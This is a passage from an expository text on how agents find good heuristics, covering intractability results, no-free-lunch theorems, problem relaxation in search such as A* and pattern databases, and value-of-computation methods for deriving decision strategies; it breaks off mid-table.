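The result is more damaging to the claim that evolution explains how people get good heuristics. Lieder and Griffiths, for example, suggest that people rarely have to find a resource-rational heuristic themselves, because evolution has already solved that problem for most decisions. Rich and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the mind to evolution without making it any easier. They guess that evolution helped by giving people the ability to set up their own strategies, and that the problems people face tend to be ones they can solve.

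An agent that sets up its own strategies has to decide what to think about, and this can be intractable too. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, studied three such decisions. In one, an agent divides its thinking time among several problems. Suppose it has an hour. It could spend 40 minutes on plan A and save $90, or 30 minutes each on plans B and C and save $50 on each. Plan A has the best return per minute, but B and C together save more. With many plans, the choice resembles packing a bag with a weight limit, and Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete. (If the agent has only 60 minutes and counts them in whole minutes, a standard method solves it quickly. The hardness appears when the numbers are large or very precise.)

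In another of their problems, the agent can investigate some actions before choosing one. Deciding which to investigate is NP-hard even when each action is extremely simple to evaluate. In the last problem, the agent can use a limited number of tests to work out what state the world is in. Choosing the tests is NP-hard under a natural restriction, and without that restriction it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are even harder. So an agent can't always avoid the difficulty of finding a heuristic by working out the best way to think.

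### What a search has to assume

These results concern a searcher who has a full description of the environment. An agent often lacks one and can learn how good a candidate is only by trying it. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all search methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

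Suppose each of three heuristics either works or doesn't, which gives eight possible patterns. If all eight are equally likely, an agent has a 4 in 8 chance of finding a working heuristic on its first try, 6 in 8 within two tries and 7 in 8 within three. The order in which the agent tries them doesn't affect these chances, even if it changes the order after a failure, because the result for one heuristic gives no information about the others.

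The theorem assumes that the patterns are equally likely. Suppose instead that the first two heuristics are similar, so either both work or neither does. An agent that tries the first and then the third has a 3 in 4 chance of finding one that works. If it tries the first and then the second, its chance is only 2 in 4. An agent that knows which heuristics are alike can therefore choose the better search.

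In most real environments, a small change to a heuristic often makes only a small difference to its results, so the average over all possible patterns isn't a good guide to what an agent will experience. But the theorem does mean that no search method beats the others in every environment. A method that does better than random search has to fit the problems the agent meets, so the agent must either start with such a method or learn one.

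### Worst cases and ordinary ones

NP-hardness describes the worst case. It means that every polynomial-time method fails on some environments, but those environments may be rare, and an agent may never meet one. The philosopher Richard Samuels, whom Rich and colleagues quote, complained that almost every interesting problem in the study of the mind is intractable in this sense, so we learn little from calling a problem intractable.

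The travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, but some cases of it are easy. If the cities form a ring with none inside it, the shortest route just goes round the ring, and Sweers notes that the problem stays easy as long as only a few cities are inside. A salesman who only visits cities on the coast of an island may therefore never notice that the problem is intractable in general.

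Rich and colleagues accept that the hardness may come from unusual environments, but they reply that someone who thinks people have good toolboxes should then say which features of real environments make those toolboxes easy to find. This request is reasonable because the features that make a heuristic work well aren't necessarily the ones that help an agent find it, as their result about guaranteed toolboxes shows. For example, fame may predict who wins at tennis, but a person still has to discover that fame is the cue to look at.

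People and dogs catch flying objects by running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This is a very good heuristic, but such examples don't show that learning or evolution would find a good heuristic for most of the things people do. Psychologists choose which tasks and environments to study, and they can usually find a heuristic that suits the task.

Still, the reply doesn't show that real toolboxes were hard to find. The reduction from the seating problem uses an environment built to be difficult, with a strict limit on the number of cues. Without that limit, the agent could add groups one at a time until it had covered every guest. Toolbox theorists claim that heuristics are short, so some limit is fair, but nobody has shown that people's toolboxes have to be close to the shortest possible.

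The proofs therefore rule out any fast method, whether learning or evolution, that finds a good enough toolbox of a given size in every environment that has one. A fast method might still work in most of the environments people meet, a somewhat larger toolbox might be easy to find, or an agent might get by with a toolbox below the threshold. Researchers would have to measure real environments to find out, and the theorems only help them decide what to measure.

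### Evolution as a searcher

Rich and colleagues apply these limits to evolution by treating it as a randomised process of mutation, reproduction and selection, even though it isn't a computer program with a goal. Computer scientists widely believe that if a randomised method can solve a problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error, a non-random method can too. If that's right, random mutation doesn't get around NP-hardness, and neither does adding another randomised process such as cultural evolution.

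Evolution could also have found a good set of heuristics by luck. Rich and colleagues compare this to a coin landing tails 100 times in a row. A fair coin could do that, but anyone who saw it would look for a better explanation, such as a coin that can only land tails. And because environments keep changing, finding one good set by luck wouldn't be enough.

In *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues (2015) simulated the evolution of toolboxes of heuristics and found that they became good enough to survive but not good at making decisions. The researchers generated each environment from a hidden toolbox with five selector cues and five heuristics of five cues each, so a perfect toolbox always existed. They started with 500 simple, random toolboxes. A toolbox's fitness was the share of situations in which it chose correctly, and they counted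 0.5 or more as ecologically rational.

Fitter toolboxes were more likely to survive and reproduce. In the baseline condition, the chance was 65% for a toolbox that was always wrong, 73% for one with a fitness of 0.2 and 81% for one with a fitness of 0.5. Every parent had one child and a 33.3% chance of a second. The researchers raised the death rate slightly in another condition and raised the chance of a second child to 47.4% in a third. They ran each condition 20 times.

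| Condition | Populations that survived | Average fitness, all populations | Average fitness, surviving populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 0.028 | none survived |
| Higher death rate | 20% | 0.041 | 0.071 |
| More children | 80% | 0.041 | 0.044 |

Even the surviving populations made the right decision less than 8% of the time on average. Having more children kept populations alive but didn't make them much better at deciding. Otworowska and colleagues suggest that good toolboxes didn't spread because mutation and the mixing of parents' toolboxes usually gave children worse ones, and those children could still survive.

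The simulation gave toolboxes little opportunity to evolve. In the baseline condition, a toolbox that was always wrong left 0.65 × 1.33 children on average, or about 0.87, and one that was right half the time left about 1.08, which is a fairly small advantage. At 0.87 children each, a population of 500 dies out in roughly 45 generations, so most populations had little time to improve. Different mutation and survival rates, or a much larger population, might have given a different result.

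They also estimated how long evolution would need to produce a toolbox with a fitness of 0.5 in an environment with ten events and 50 possible actions. There are about 10^27 possible toolboxes of the size they considered, and about 1.9 in a billion reach that fitness. Assuming 500 individuals and 15 years per generation, they got around 10 million years. But they treated every generation as a fresh random draw, whereas selection can keep a partly successful toolbox and build on it. By their own figures, a toolbox that has just one action and the two cues that lead to it right makes the correct decision in a quarter of all situations.

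Otworowska and colleagues say people could still acquire good toolboxes of heuristics by learning, perhaps by building a model of the environment and using it to guide the search. But learning this way takes much more information and computation than using the simple heuristics it produces.

Selection can improve a toolbox gradually only if being partly right is better than being wrong. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made this idea precise in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, every set of conditions has an ideal response, and an organism's performance is how closely its responses match the ideal on average. Selection acts only on performance. A type of ideal response is evolvable if, from any starting point, organisms can get close to it within a polynomial number of generations, with a polynomial number of mutants in each. Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond when all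 of these signals are present" are evolvable if every combination of signals is equally likely. Rules that depend on whether the number of certain signals is odd or even are not evolvable, because an organism that tracks all but one of the right signals gives the correct response only half the time, and selection doesn't favor it over one that guesses.

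## Getting a heuristic by simplifying the problem

An agent that has a description of its problem can sometimes derive a heuristic from it, without testing candidate heuristics. It ignores one of the problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that results, and uses that solution to estimate how much distance, time or other resources the real one will take. Computer scientists call this relaxation. For example, a hiker can estimate the length of her walk to a hut by measuring the straight-line distance and ignoring the cliffs and rivers in between. The measurement takes seconds, and the real walk can't be shorter than the distance she measures.

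### The sliding-tile puzzle

The Eight Puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame with one empty square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square. Here are a starting position and the goal:

| Start | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 5 2 | 1 2 3 |
| 4 3 6 | 4 5 6 |
| 7 8 · | 7 8 · |

Suppose tiles could slide over each other, so that a tile could move to any neighbouring square, even an occupied one. Each tile could then move directly to its goal square. The 5 needs one move, the 2 needs one and the 3 needs two, for a total of four. This total is called the Manhattan distance, after Manhattan's street grid.

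The real puzzle takes six moves. The tiles next to the empty square, 6 and 8, are already in place, so the first move has to push one of them out and a later move has to bring it back.

A* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, and it can use estimates like this one. It keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet expanded, where expanding a position means generating every position one move away. For each position on the list, it adds the number of moves made so far, *g*, to the estimated number remaining, *h*. It always expands the position with the lowest total next, and it stops when that position is the goal. On this puzzle, it finds the following path:

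| Latest move | *g* | *h* | *g* + *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 down | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 right | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 down | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 left | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 up | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 up | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Only one position off this path has a total as low as 6. It is reached by moving the 8 first, and every position after it has a total of at least 8. A* therefore expands at most seven positions before it reaches the goal. A blind search, which works outwards from the start without estimates, has to expand all 51 positions fewer than six moves away.

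The estimate never exceeds the number of moves actually needed, because dropping a constraint only makes more moves legal. Every solution to the real puzzle still works in the simplified one, so the shortest simplified solution can't be longer than the shortest real one. Such estimates are called admissible, and they guarantee that A* finds a shortest solution. When A* picks the goal with a total of 6, every position left on the list has a total of at least 6. Because the estimates are never too high, any solution through one of those positions takes at least 6 moves.

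### Relaxing a problem automatically

A program can generate relaxations if it has the rules in a suitable form. Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992), in *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, describe how the computer scientist Judea Pearl did this for the Eight Puzzle in 1984. A tile can move from one square to another if the tile is on the first square, the second square is empty, and the two squares are adjacent. Deleting conditions from this rule produces different heuristics:

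| Condition deleted | What tiles can do | Estimate for the start above |
|---|---|---|
| The second square is empty | Slide over each other | 4 |
| The squares are adjacent | Jump into the empty square from anywhere | 4 |
| Both | Jump to any square | 3 |

The last estimate is the number of misplaced tiles. It can never be higher than the other two, since its simplified problem allows every move that theirs allow.

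Deleting a condition is easy, but the simplified problem may still be hard to solve. The Eight Puzzle has 181,440 positions reachable from a given start. Letting tiles share a square increases the number to 9^8, or about 43 million. The larger puzzle is easier only because the tiles no longer block each other, so one can solve it as eight separate puzzles, each with one tile and nine positions, and add up the numbers of moves.

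*Discovering admissible heuristics by abstracting and optimizing* (Mostow and Prieditis, 1989) presented ABSOLVER, a program that looks for simplifications with shortcuts like this. Mostow and Prieditis described it as apparently the first program to generate heuristics that guarantee optimal solutions. *Machine Discovery of Effective Admissible Heuristics* (Prieditis, 1993) describes its successor, ABSOLVER II, which can derive Manhattan distance by checking what makes two tiles depend on each other. Moving tile 1 changes which square is empty, and tile 2 needs an empty square to move into. The program deletes the requirement for an empty square, removes the empty square from the goal, and finds that the puzzle now splits into separate parts. According to Prieditis, ABSOLVER II also found the first known effective admissible heuristic for Rubik's Cube.

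Planning programs apply relaxation to tasks that consist of actions, each of which makes some facts true and others false. In *delete relaxation*, the program assumes that actions never make facts false. Suppose a courier has three deliveries, each 5 km from the depot in a different direction. Her shortest route is 25 km, because she has to return to the depot twice. Under delete relaxation, she is still at the depot after driving away from it, so the total is 15 km.

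Finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard in general even after this simplification, so many planners approximate it. Some use only the most expensive single goal, which would be 5 km here. Haslum, Bonet and Geffner, in *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning*, identify this as a serious limitation of one widely used family of estimates, which capture only the cost of critical paths in a relaxed problem. (Researchers now also have language models write planning heuristics directly as programs.)

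### When the estimate costs more than it saves

Good estimates reduce the work A* does in the original problem, but computing them also takes work. Valtorta (1983) proved in *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates* that if A* computes its estimates by blind search in the simplified problem, it does at least as much work in total as a blind search of the original.

Suppose the shortest solution has 20 moves, and A* reaches a certain position after 8. It can skip that position only if the estimate from there is at least 12. To get an estimate that high, the blind search has to expand every position fewer than 12 moves away in the simplified problem. The positions that A* avoids by stopping there are also fewer than 12 moves away, because a blind search of the original problem would have reached them in fewer than 20 moves from the start, and the extra moves in the simplified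 problem can only bring them closer. The blind search has therefore already expanded, in the simplified problem, every position that A* avoids in the original.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The simplified problem keeps all the original positions and only adds moves or makes them cheaper.
- The estimates come from blind search, and the work of computing them counts.
- Expanding a position costs the same in both problems. Valtorta calls this a "remarkable shortcoming" of his measure.
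- The comparison is for one start and one goal, so the agent can't spread the cost of the estimates over many problems.

Hansson and colleagues proved that it doesn't help either to simplify the simplified problem again and use A* there too. Apart from differences in how the algorithm breaks ties, A* does at least as well if it skips the middle problem and uses the simplest one directly.

Their theorem doesn't cover problems that split into independent parts, but solving these can also take too much computation. Mostow and Prieditis studied a heuristic called X-Y, in which a tile can move sideways only into the column with the empty square, and up or down only into the row with it. X-Y is never less accurate than Manhattan distance, and it splits into one problem for rows and one for columns. But when they computed X-Y with a search guided by Manhattan distance, the whole search took about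 six times as long as with Manhattan distance alone.

### Formulas, merged positions and stored tables

Manhattan distance is worth using because it doesn't require a search. The program looks up how far each tile is from its goal position and adds the distances. After a move, it only has to update the distance for the tile that moved.

An agent can also simplify a problem by merging positions instead of adding moves. *Hierarchical A\**, by Holte, Perez and colleagues, gives the example of crossing a square grid along its bottom edge. On a 100-by-100 grid, blind search expands 4,950 squares. If the agent treats each column as a single position, one search through the 100 columns gives a perfect estimate for every square. A* then expands only the squares along the bottom edge, so the two searches together make about 200 expansions. Valtorta's theorem doesn't apply because each expansion in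 the simplified problem represents a whole column of the original.

Merging positions isn't guaranteed to reduce the amount of searching, though. Holte and colleagues tested it on eight kinds of problem and counted all the positions expanded. The problems included the Tower of Hanoi, a five-tile sliding puzzle, and Fool's Disk, in which the player rotates four rings of numbers until the numbers along each radius add up to 12.

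| Problem | Blind search | Merged positions | Merged positions, reusing earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1,069 | 18,829 | 3,174 |
| Five-tile puzzle | 348 | 3,119 | 560 |
| Fool's Disk | 1,635 | 12,680 | 1,525 |

The basic version did badly because it searched the same merged positions again and again. Reusing earlier results made the method better than blind search on five of the eight problems, and merging positions into larger groups as well made it better on all eight.

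If many problems share a goal, the agent can solve the simplified problem once from every position and store the answers in a table called a pattern database. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, used this method to find what he believed were the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, but ignoring the 12 edge pieces leaves only about 88 million arrangements of the eight corner pieces. Korf's program worked backwards from the solved cube and recorded how many moves each arrangement needed to solve. It did the same for two groups of six edge pieces.

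The three tables took about an hour to build and used 82 megabytes. For each position in the search, the program looked up a number in each table and used the largest as its estimate. It couldn't add the numbers, because one twist moves both corner and edge pieces, and the sum would count it twice. The estimates averaged 8.9 moves, compared with 5.5 for a version of Manhattan distance for the edge pieces. Korf calculated that with this version of Manhattan distance, solving cubes 18 moves from the goal would take over 250 years. With the tables, a complete search to that depth should take less than four weeks.

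Korf solved ten random cubes, one in 16 moves, three in 17 and six in 18. The hardest required generating about a trillion positions, which takes about 17 days at 700,000 per second. Building the tables took an hour, so it was worthwhile even for one difficult cube, and later cubes with the same goal could reuse them. Korf suggested that search time is roughly proportional to the number of positions in the problem divided by the number of entries in the tables, so doubling the memory should halve the time. This rule predicted about 250 billion positions per cube, and the actual average was about 353 billion.

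### Relaxation as a general method

People can plan things they have never done before, such as a wedding or a move abroad. They can't have a ready-made heuristic for every such task, and checking complete plans one at a time would take too long. Instead, they may produce new heuristics when they need them by relaxing the problem, which works for any problem with constraints.

Suppose someone is arranging a meeting for five colleagues from different cities. She could start by ignoring cost, travel and rooms, and look only for days when everyone is free. If she finds three, she has ruled out most plans without considering them in detail. She then brings back the other constraints. Each remaining question, such as how to get one colleague there by ten, is a smaller planning problem that she can simplify in the same way.

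The resulting heuristics can also help with other goals. If her colleagues are always busy, looking for a free day first is a good way to plan a conference or a birthday party too. Many constraints come from the environment and stay the same when the goal changes, so an agent has reason to remember which ones usually matter.

She still has to find days and trains to consider by trial and error, but simplifying the problem can make this manageable. If a plan has six features with ten options each, there are a million complete plans, but settling the features one at a time means considering only 60 options. The reduction is smaller when later choices often force her to change earlier ones.

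She might also skip relaxation and reuse last year's plan. Both methods replace her problem with a related one that is easier, either because it has fewer constraints or because she already knows the answer. But if "relaxation" meant any such replacement, it would cover almost any shortcut. "General-purpose search" can become too broad in the same way. If it means anything that takes in a goal and returns a good plan, it includes formulas that go straight to the answer, such as the one for fitting a line to data. Success on many different tasks therefore isn't enough to show that a person or a trained neural network uses general-purpose search.

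The account also leaves out how she knew to start with dates. Starting with the catering would have ruled out almost nothing.

### How people simplify a maze

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people leave out the right things. Participants moved a dot through mazes on a screen, and in the first experiment each maze had seven obstacles. Leaving an obstacle out of one's mental picture relaxes the problem, because it allows moves that the real maze doesn't. Unlike A*, which only uses the length of the simplified plan as an estimate, a person acts on the plan, so she may run into an obstacle she left out.

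The researchers scored each possible mental picture as follows:

**value = result of following its plan in the real maze − number of obstacles included**

A person loses one point for each step she takes and one for each obstacle she considers. If she considers all seven obstacles and finds a 12-step route, her score is −12 − 7 = −19. If she considers only the two that affect her route and finds the same route, she scores −14. If she ignores all seven, she may plan a route through an obstacle and get stuck. An obstacle is worth considering only if leaving it out would lower her score by more than one point.

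In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that were worth including according to the model. But an obstacle's distance from the path a person took predicted awareness better, so people might simply have noticed the obstacles they passed.

Ho and colleagues also designed mazes in which some important obstacles were far from the best route. After each maze, participants saw two possible locations for an obstacle and chose which one had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence better than any of ten alternatives, including ones based on distance and on the side effects of ordinary search. The researchers had one other group look at the same patterns without planning, and another follow a trail of markers along an earlier participant's route. The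 model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers.

In another version, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle's location to reveal it. They were more likely to look at the obstacles that the model predicted they would consider, and looked at them for longer. This is better evidence about planning because it doesn't rely on what people remembered afterwards.

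The experiments support the claim that people pay attention to roughly the right obstacles, but they don't show how people know which ones those are. To make its predictions, the model solved the maze once for every possible combination of obstacles. With seven obstacles, that means solving 128 mazes, which takes more computation than solving the full maze once. Ho and colleagues say that their procedure isn't meant to describe what happens in people's heads, and they leave open how people find good simplifications.

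*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the model to traffic, where a driver who thinks only about the car she is overtaking may hit another one in the passing lane. Here too, she needs some sign that the other car matters before she has made a plan that includes it.

### Choosing what to leave out

Choosing a simplification is itself a search. If an agent could ignore any of 20 kinds of fact in a problem, it has about a million combinations to consider. Many are useless because the simplified problem is still too hard to solve or no longer resembles the original. In *Generating Effective Admissible Heuristics by Abstraction and Reconstitution*, Prieditis and Janakiraman (1993) note that making an estimate quick to compute often requires dropping so much detail that the estimate becomes inaccurate. They propose putting some of the detail back after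 solving the simplified problem.

The first ABSOLVER tried every combination, which took too long on most problems. ABSOLVER II has a table listing which simplifications are likely to make which shortcuts possible. Prieditis compiled it from his experience of deriving heuristics by hand.

The program also uses rules of thumb to decide what to try next. In Fool's Disk, there are 32 ways to place a ring, and the program combines radii to make some of these ways identical. It scores all 28 pairs of radii by how many identical results they would produce, combines the best pair, and repeats. After four rounds, it has combined each radius with the one opposite, which leaves 16 distinct ways to place a ring. It then treats the simplified problem as a new one and simplifies it further. It never reconsiders a pair it has combined, so it avoids checking most of the possible groupings but could miss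 a better one.

ABSOLVER II stops at the first simplification that meets its requirements, which makes it a satisficer. Holte and colleagues report that it produced heuristics that saved more computation than they required for seven of the 13 problems it was applied to. In five of those seven, the program also needed a shortcut for solving the simplified problem.

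## Working out which thoughts are worth their cost

A satisficer like ABSOLVER II may stop when a little more searching would have been worthwhile. An agent could do better if it knew how much another step of thinking was worth. The usual way to calculate this comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who defined the value of computation in 1991. The statistician I. J. Good had already suggested in 1968 that a chess program could use the idea to control its search, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) recount in *Selecting Computations*.

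In its simplest form, the definition is

**value of computation = expected value of the best action after the computation − value of the best action now − cost of the computation**

Suppose option A is worth 5, and option B is worth 0 or 8 with equal chance. The agent can find out what B is worth at a cost of 1. If it doesn't look, it should take A, because B is worth only 4 on average. If it looks, half the time it finds an 8 and takes B, and half the time it finds a 0 and takes A, so it gets 6.5 on average. The value of looking is 6.5 − 5 − 1 = 0.5, so it should look.

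Looking is useful here only because it might change the agent's choice. If A gave 9 points, the agent would choose A whatever B gave, so looking would just waste 1 point. Looking helps most when the two options seem equally good. It would raise the average score from 4 to 6 if A gave 4 points, but only from 7 to 7.5 if A gave 7, which is less than the 1 point lost by looking.

### Where looking one step ahead fails

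Now suppose A is worth 6.5, and B is the sum of two hidden parts, each of which is 0 or 4 with equal chance. Each look reveals one part and reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1. After one look, the agent expects B to be worth either 2 or 6, and it prefers A in both cases. No single look can change its choice, so the formula gives each look a value of −0.1 and the agent takes A.

This is a mistake. The agent should look at the first part, and look at the second only if the first is 4. Both parts are 4 a quarter of the time, and the agent then gets 8 instead of 6.5, which adds 0.375 on average. The agent always looks at the first part and looks at the second part half the time, which subtracts 0.15 on average. The plan therefore gains a net 0.225 on average.

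The same thing can happen in more realistic decisions. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager who runs weather simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit, so she should evacuate if the chance of a bad hit is above 5%. She starts out thinking it is 10%. One reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 5%, which makes the two choices equally good, so one simulation alone can't improve her decision. A second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to about 3%, which makes not evacuating the better choice.

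Russell and Wefald's full definition avoids the mistake. It counts the improvement the agent can expect if it does the computation and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The one-step version is a shortcut that works well when each computation helps less than the one before. Otherwise, an agent using it tends to stop too early. Hay and colleagues proved that the agent never computes for too long by the standard of the full definition. If a computation is worth doing on its own, some computation must also be worth doing under the full definition, because the agent can always stop after the first.

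### Thinking as a series of decisions

To use the full definition, an agent has to plan its thinking in the way a traveller plans a route. Hay and colleagues set this up as a *meta-level decision process*, which has four parts:

| Part | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States | What the agent has found out so far | The first part is 4 and the second is unknown |
| Actions | The computations it can do next, and stopping | Look at a part, or stop |
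| Transitions | The probability of each result, given the earlier ones | Each part is 0 or 4 with equal chance |
| Rewards | Minus the cost of each computation and, on stopping, the expected value of the action that now looks best | −0.1 for each look, then the payoff expected from A or B |

A small process like this one can be solved by working backwards from the states in which there is nothing left to look at:

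| What the agent knows | Value of stopping | Value of looking | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts are 4 | 8 | | Take B |
| Both parts, and at least one is 0 | 6.5 | | Take A |
| The first part is 4 | 6.5 | 7.15 | Look |
| The first part is 0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | Take A |
| Nothing | 6.5 | 6.725 | Look |

The last column is a complete decision procedure. The agent checks the first part and takes A if it's 0. Otherwise, it checks the second part and takes B only if that is also 4. Like Take The Best, the procedure specifies where to look, when to stop and what to choose. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* describes any heuristic as a rule for selecting computations based on the results of earlier ones. Solving the meta-level process therefore produces a heuristic without anyone having to propose it first.

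In this example, the procedure always finds the better option. If each look reduced the payoff by 0.3, the best procedure would be to take A immediately, which would miss an 8 a quarter of the time.

Surprisingly, what an agent should think about first can depend on an option it has nothing to learn about. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and looking at either to find out which reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the third option is so bad that nobody would take it, the agent should look at the first option first, which earns 1.05 on average after that reduction, against 1.01 for starting with the second. If the third option is known to be worth 1, the agent should start with the second, which earns 1.20 against 1.14. So an agent can't rank its possible thoughts by judging each one separately, for much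 the same reason that it can't rank cues that way.

An agent can be right to keep thinking about a decision even when the total cost of thinking exceeds what the decision is worth. Suppose a person is choosing between a treatment that works half the time and a new one that works a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. She can run simulations of the new one. If she has seen five successes and five failures, she knows exactly as much about it as when she started. So if the first simulation was worth its cost, the next one is too, however many she has already run. Such long runs are rare, and Hay and colleagues proved that under the best policy, the average cost of thinking never exceeds the value of having perfect information.

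### Why the exact solution costs too much

In the example with two hidden parts, each part is unknown, 0 or 4, so there are 3² = 9 possible states of knowledge. With 24 hidden parts there are 3^24, or about 282 billion. This growth limited Callaway and colleagues when they studied planning on branching paths with hidden rewards. They could solve the process exactly for paths two or three steps long, which involve up to 15 rewards. They didn't attempt an exact solution for four steps, which involve 31 rewards, because it would have taken far more than six hours.

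Some processes are small enough to solve. Hay and colleagues showed that if one option has a known success rate and the other's could be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where *c* is the cost of each simulation as a fraction of the value of a success. When *c* is 0.01, the limit is 22, and a computer can work out the whole policy quickly.

In general, though, an agent that solved the process before each decision would do far more computation than it could save. Conitzer and Sandholm's results on choosing what to investigate already suggested this. Russell and Subramanian make the same point about Good's proposal that an agent should choose its deliberations optimally before acting. Good's own procedure for chess was nearly practical but far from optimal.

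### An approximation with four weights

Callaway and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate the value of a computation. The expected benefit of doing a computation and then continuing sensibly should be at least the benefit of doing it and then deciding immediately. It can't be more than the benefit of knowing everything. Both limits are much easier to calculate than the true value, so the method takes a weighted average of them, together with a third quantity that usually lies in between:

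**estimate = *w*₁ × gain from this computation alone + *w*₂ × gain from knowing everything + *w*₃ × gain from knowing everything relevant to this computation − *w*₄ × cost**

The first three weights add up to 1. The last is at least 1, because one computation may lead to others that also use computing power. The agent does the computation with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is above zero.

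The earlier example with two hidden parts shows how the estimate works, using invented weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1.5. At the start, one look alone gains nothing and knowing everything gains 0.375, so the estimate is 0.1875 − 0.15 = 0.0375, and the agent looks. If it finds a 0, learning more would not change its choice, so the estimate is −0.15 and it stops. If it finds a 4, both gains are 0.75, so the estimate is 0.60 and it looks again. These weights reproduce the best procedure, which the one-step formula did not produce.

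A program finds the weights by trying one set, measuring how well it performs over many simulated decisions, and using all the results so far to choose the next set. The search for a heuristic therefore covers three free numbers instead of every possible procedure. There are four weights, but three of them must add up to a fixed total, so any two of those three determine the other.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem:

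- **When to stop thinking about a yes/no prediction.** The learned policy was never more than 5.2% worse than the best possible one, and on average it did 20% better than one-step reasoning.
- **Which of two to five options to think about.** It earned 0.654 on average, compared with 0.660 for the best possible policy and 0.60 for one-step reasoning. An agent that always thought for as long as it could earned 0.20.
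- **How to plan a path.** It earned 98.4% of the best possible score on short paths. On all the paths, it earned 0.392 per step against 0.307 for one-step reasoning, but nobody knows how close this is to the best score on the longer ones.

An older approximation did slightly better on the second problem. But it considers one option at a time and treats the best alternative as fixed, so it is slow when there are many options and can't be used for planning unless it is modified.

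One-step reasoning isn't always a poor choice either. In the prediction problem, when each computation carried a penalty of 0.1, the one-step value matched the true value exactly. An agent that can justify only one or two computations has little reason to plan a long series of them. When the penalty was only 0.001, the value of knowing everything became the more important part of the estimate.

The method must also be worth the time it takes to run. In the tornado problem, choosing the next simulation took a few thousandths of a second, while running one took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, the manager did better by choosing her simulations this way than by spreading them evenly over the cities. They didn't count the time spent finding the weights, which they had done beforehand.

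### Deriving heuristics for gambles

In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) used the method to derive heuristics for a well-known laboratory task called Mouselab. A participant sees a grid with six gambles as columns and four possible outcomes as rows. She knows how likely each outcome is, but the payoffs are hidden. She can click on a cell to reveal what a gamble pays if that outcome occurs, usually for a fee. When she has seen enough, she picks a gamble.

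In the meta-level process for this task, the states are beliefs about how much each gamble is worth, the computations are clicks, and stopping means picking the gamble with the highest expected payoff. The agent treats a payoff as average until a click reveals it.

Suppose one outcome has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each. Payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 150 points, and a click costs 8 points. The experiment included both of these last two values. If the agent looks only one step ahead, its first click is worth about 42 points before its cost on the likely outcome and about 6 points on an unlikely one, so it should start with the likely outcome.

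If the click reveals a payoff of 50, that gamble is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 points on average. Checking the most likely outcome of another gamble is worth about 27 points, so the agent should continue. If the click reveals 200, the gamble is worth 140 points. Another click is then worth only about 4.5 points, less than the fee, so the agent should take the gamble. The agent ends up checking only the most likely outcomes and accepting the first payoff that is high enough, even though nobody specified that rule.

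Krueger and colleagues varied the size of the payoffs, the fee, and how unequal the outcome probabilities were. This gave 50 environments, and they derived a policy for each. They then sorted the resulting patterns of clicks into groups and found four strategies:

- **Take The Best** checks the most probable outcome for every gamble and picks the highest payoff.
- **Weighted Additive** checks nearly everything and calculates each gamble's expected payoff.
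- **SAT-TTB** checks the most probable outcome for one gamble after another and takes the first that pays enough.
- **SAT-TTB+** starts in the same way and then checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles.

Psychologists already knew the first two. SAT-TTB, the satisficing variant of Take The Best that Lieder reported, first appeared in an earlier version of the work by Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017), *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*. SAT-TTB+ was also new.

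The method returns a set of weights, which doesn't look like a rule anyone could follow, so the researchers did part of the discovering themselves. They decided how many groups to sort the clicks into, looked at what each group had in common and described it in words.

### Which strategies people used

In the 2017 version, the model used simple heuristics only when little was at stake. For low-stakes gambles with one very likely outcome, it always used Take The Best. When the outcomes were closer to equally likely, it picked a gamble without checking any payoffs 56% of the time, used SAT-TTB 24% of the time and Take The Best the rest of the time. It checked 4.3 of the 28 payoffs on average and still earned 87% of the possible reward. With high stakes, it checked 24.3 payoffs and earned 99%.

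Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, his dissertation, says that people appear to use the newly discovered heuristic very frequently. Krueger and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They recruited 2,368 people online, put about 47 in each of the 50 environments and had each person make 20 choices. The four strategies all turned up in people's clicks, and so did a fifth, which was to gamble without looking at anything. People's strategies mostly changed with the environment in the direction that the model predicted:

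| Environment | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
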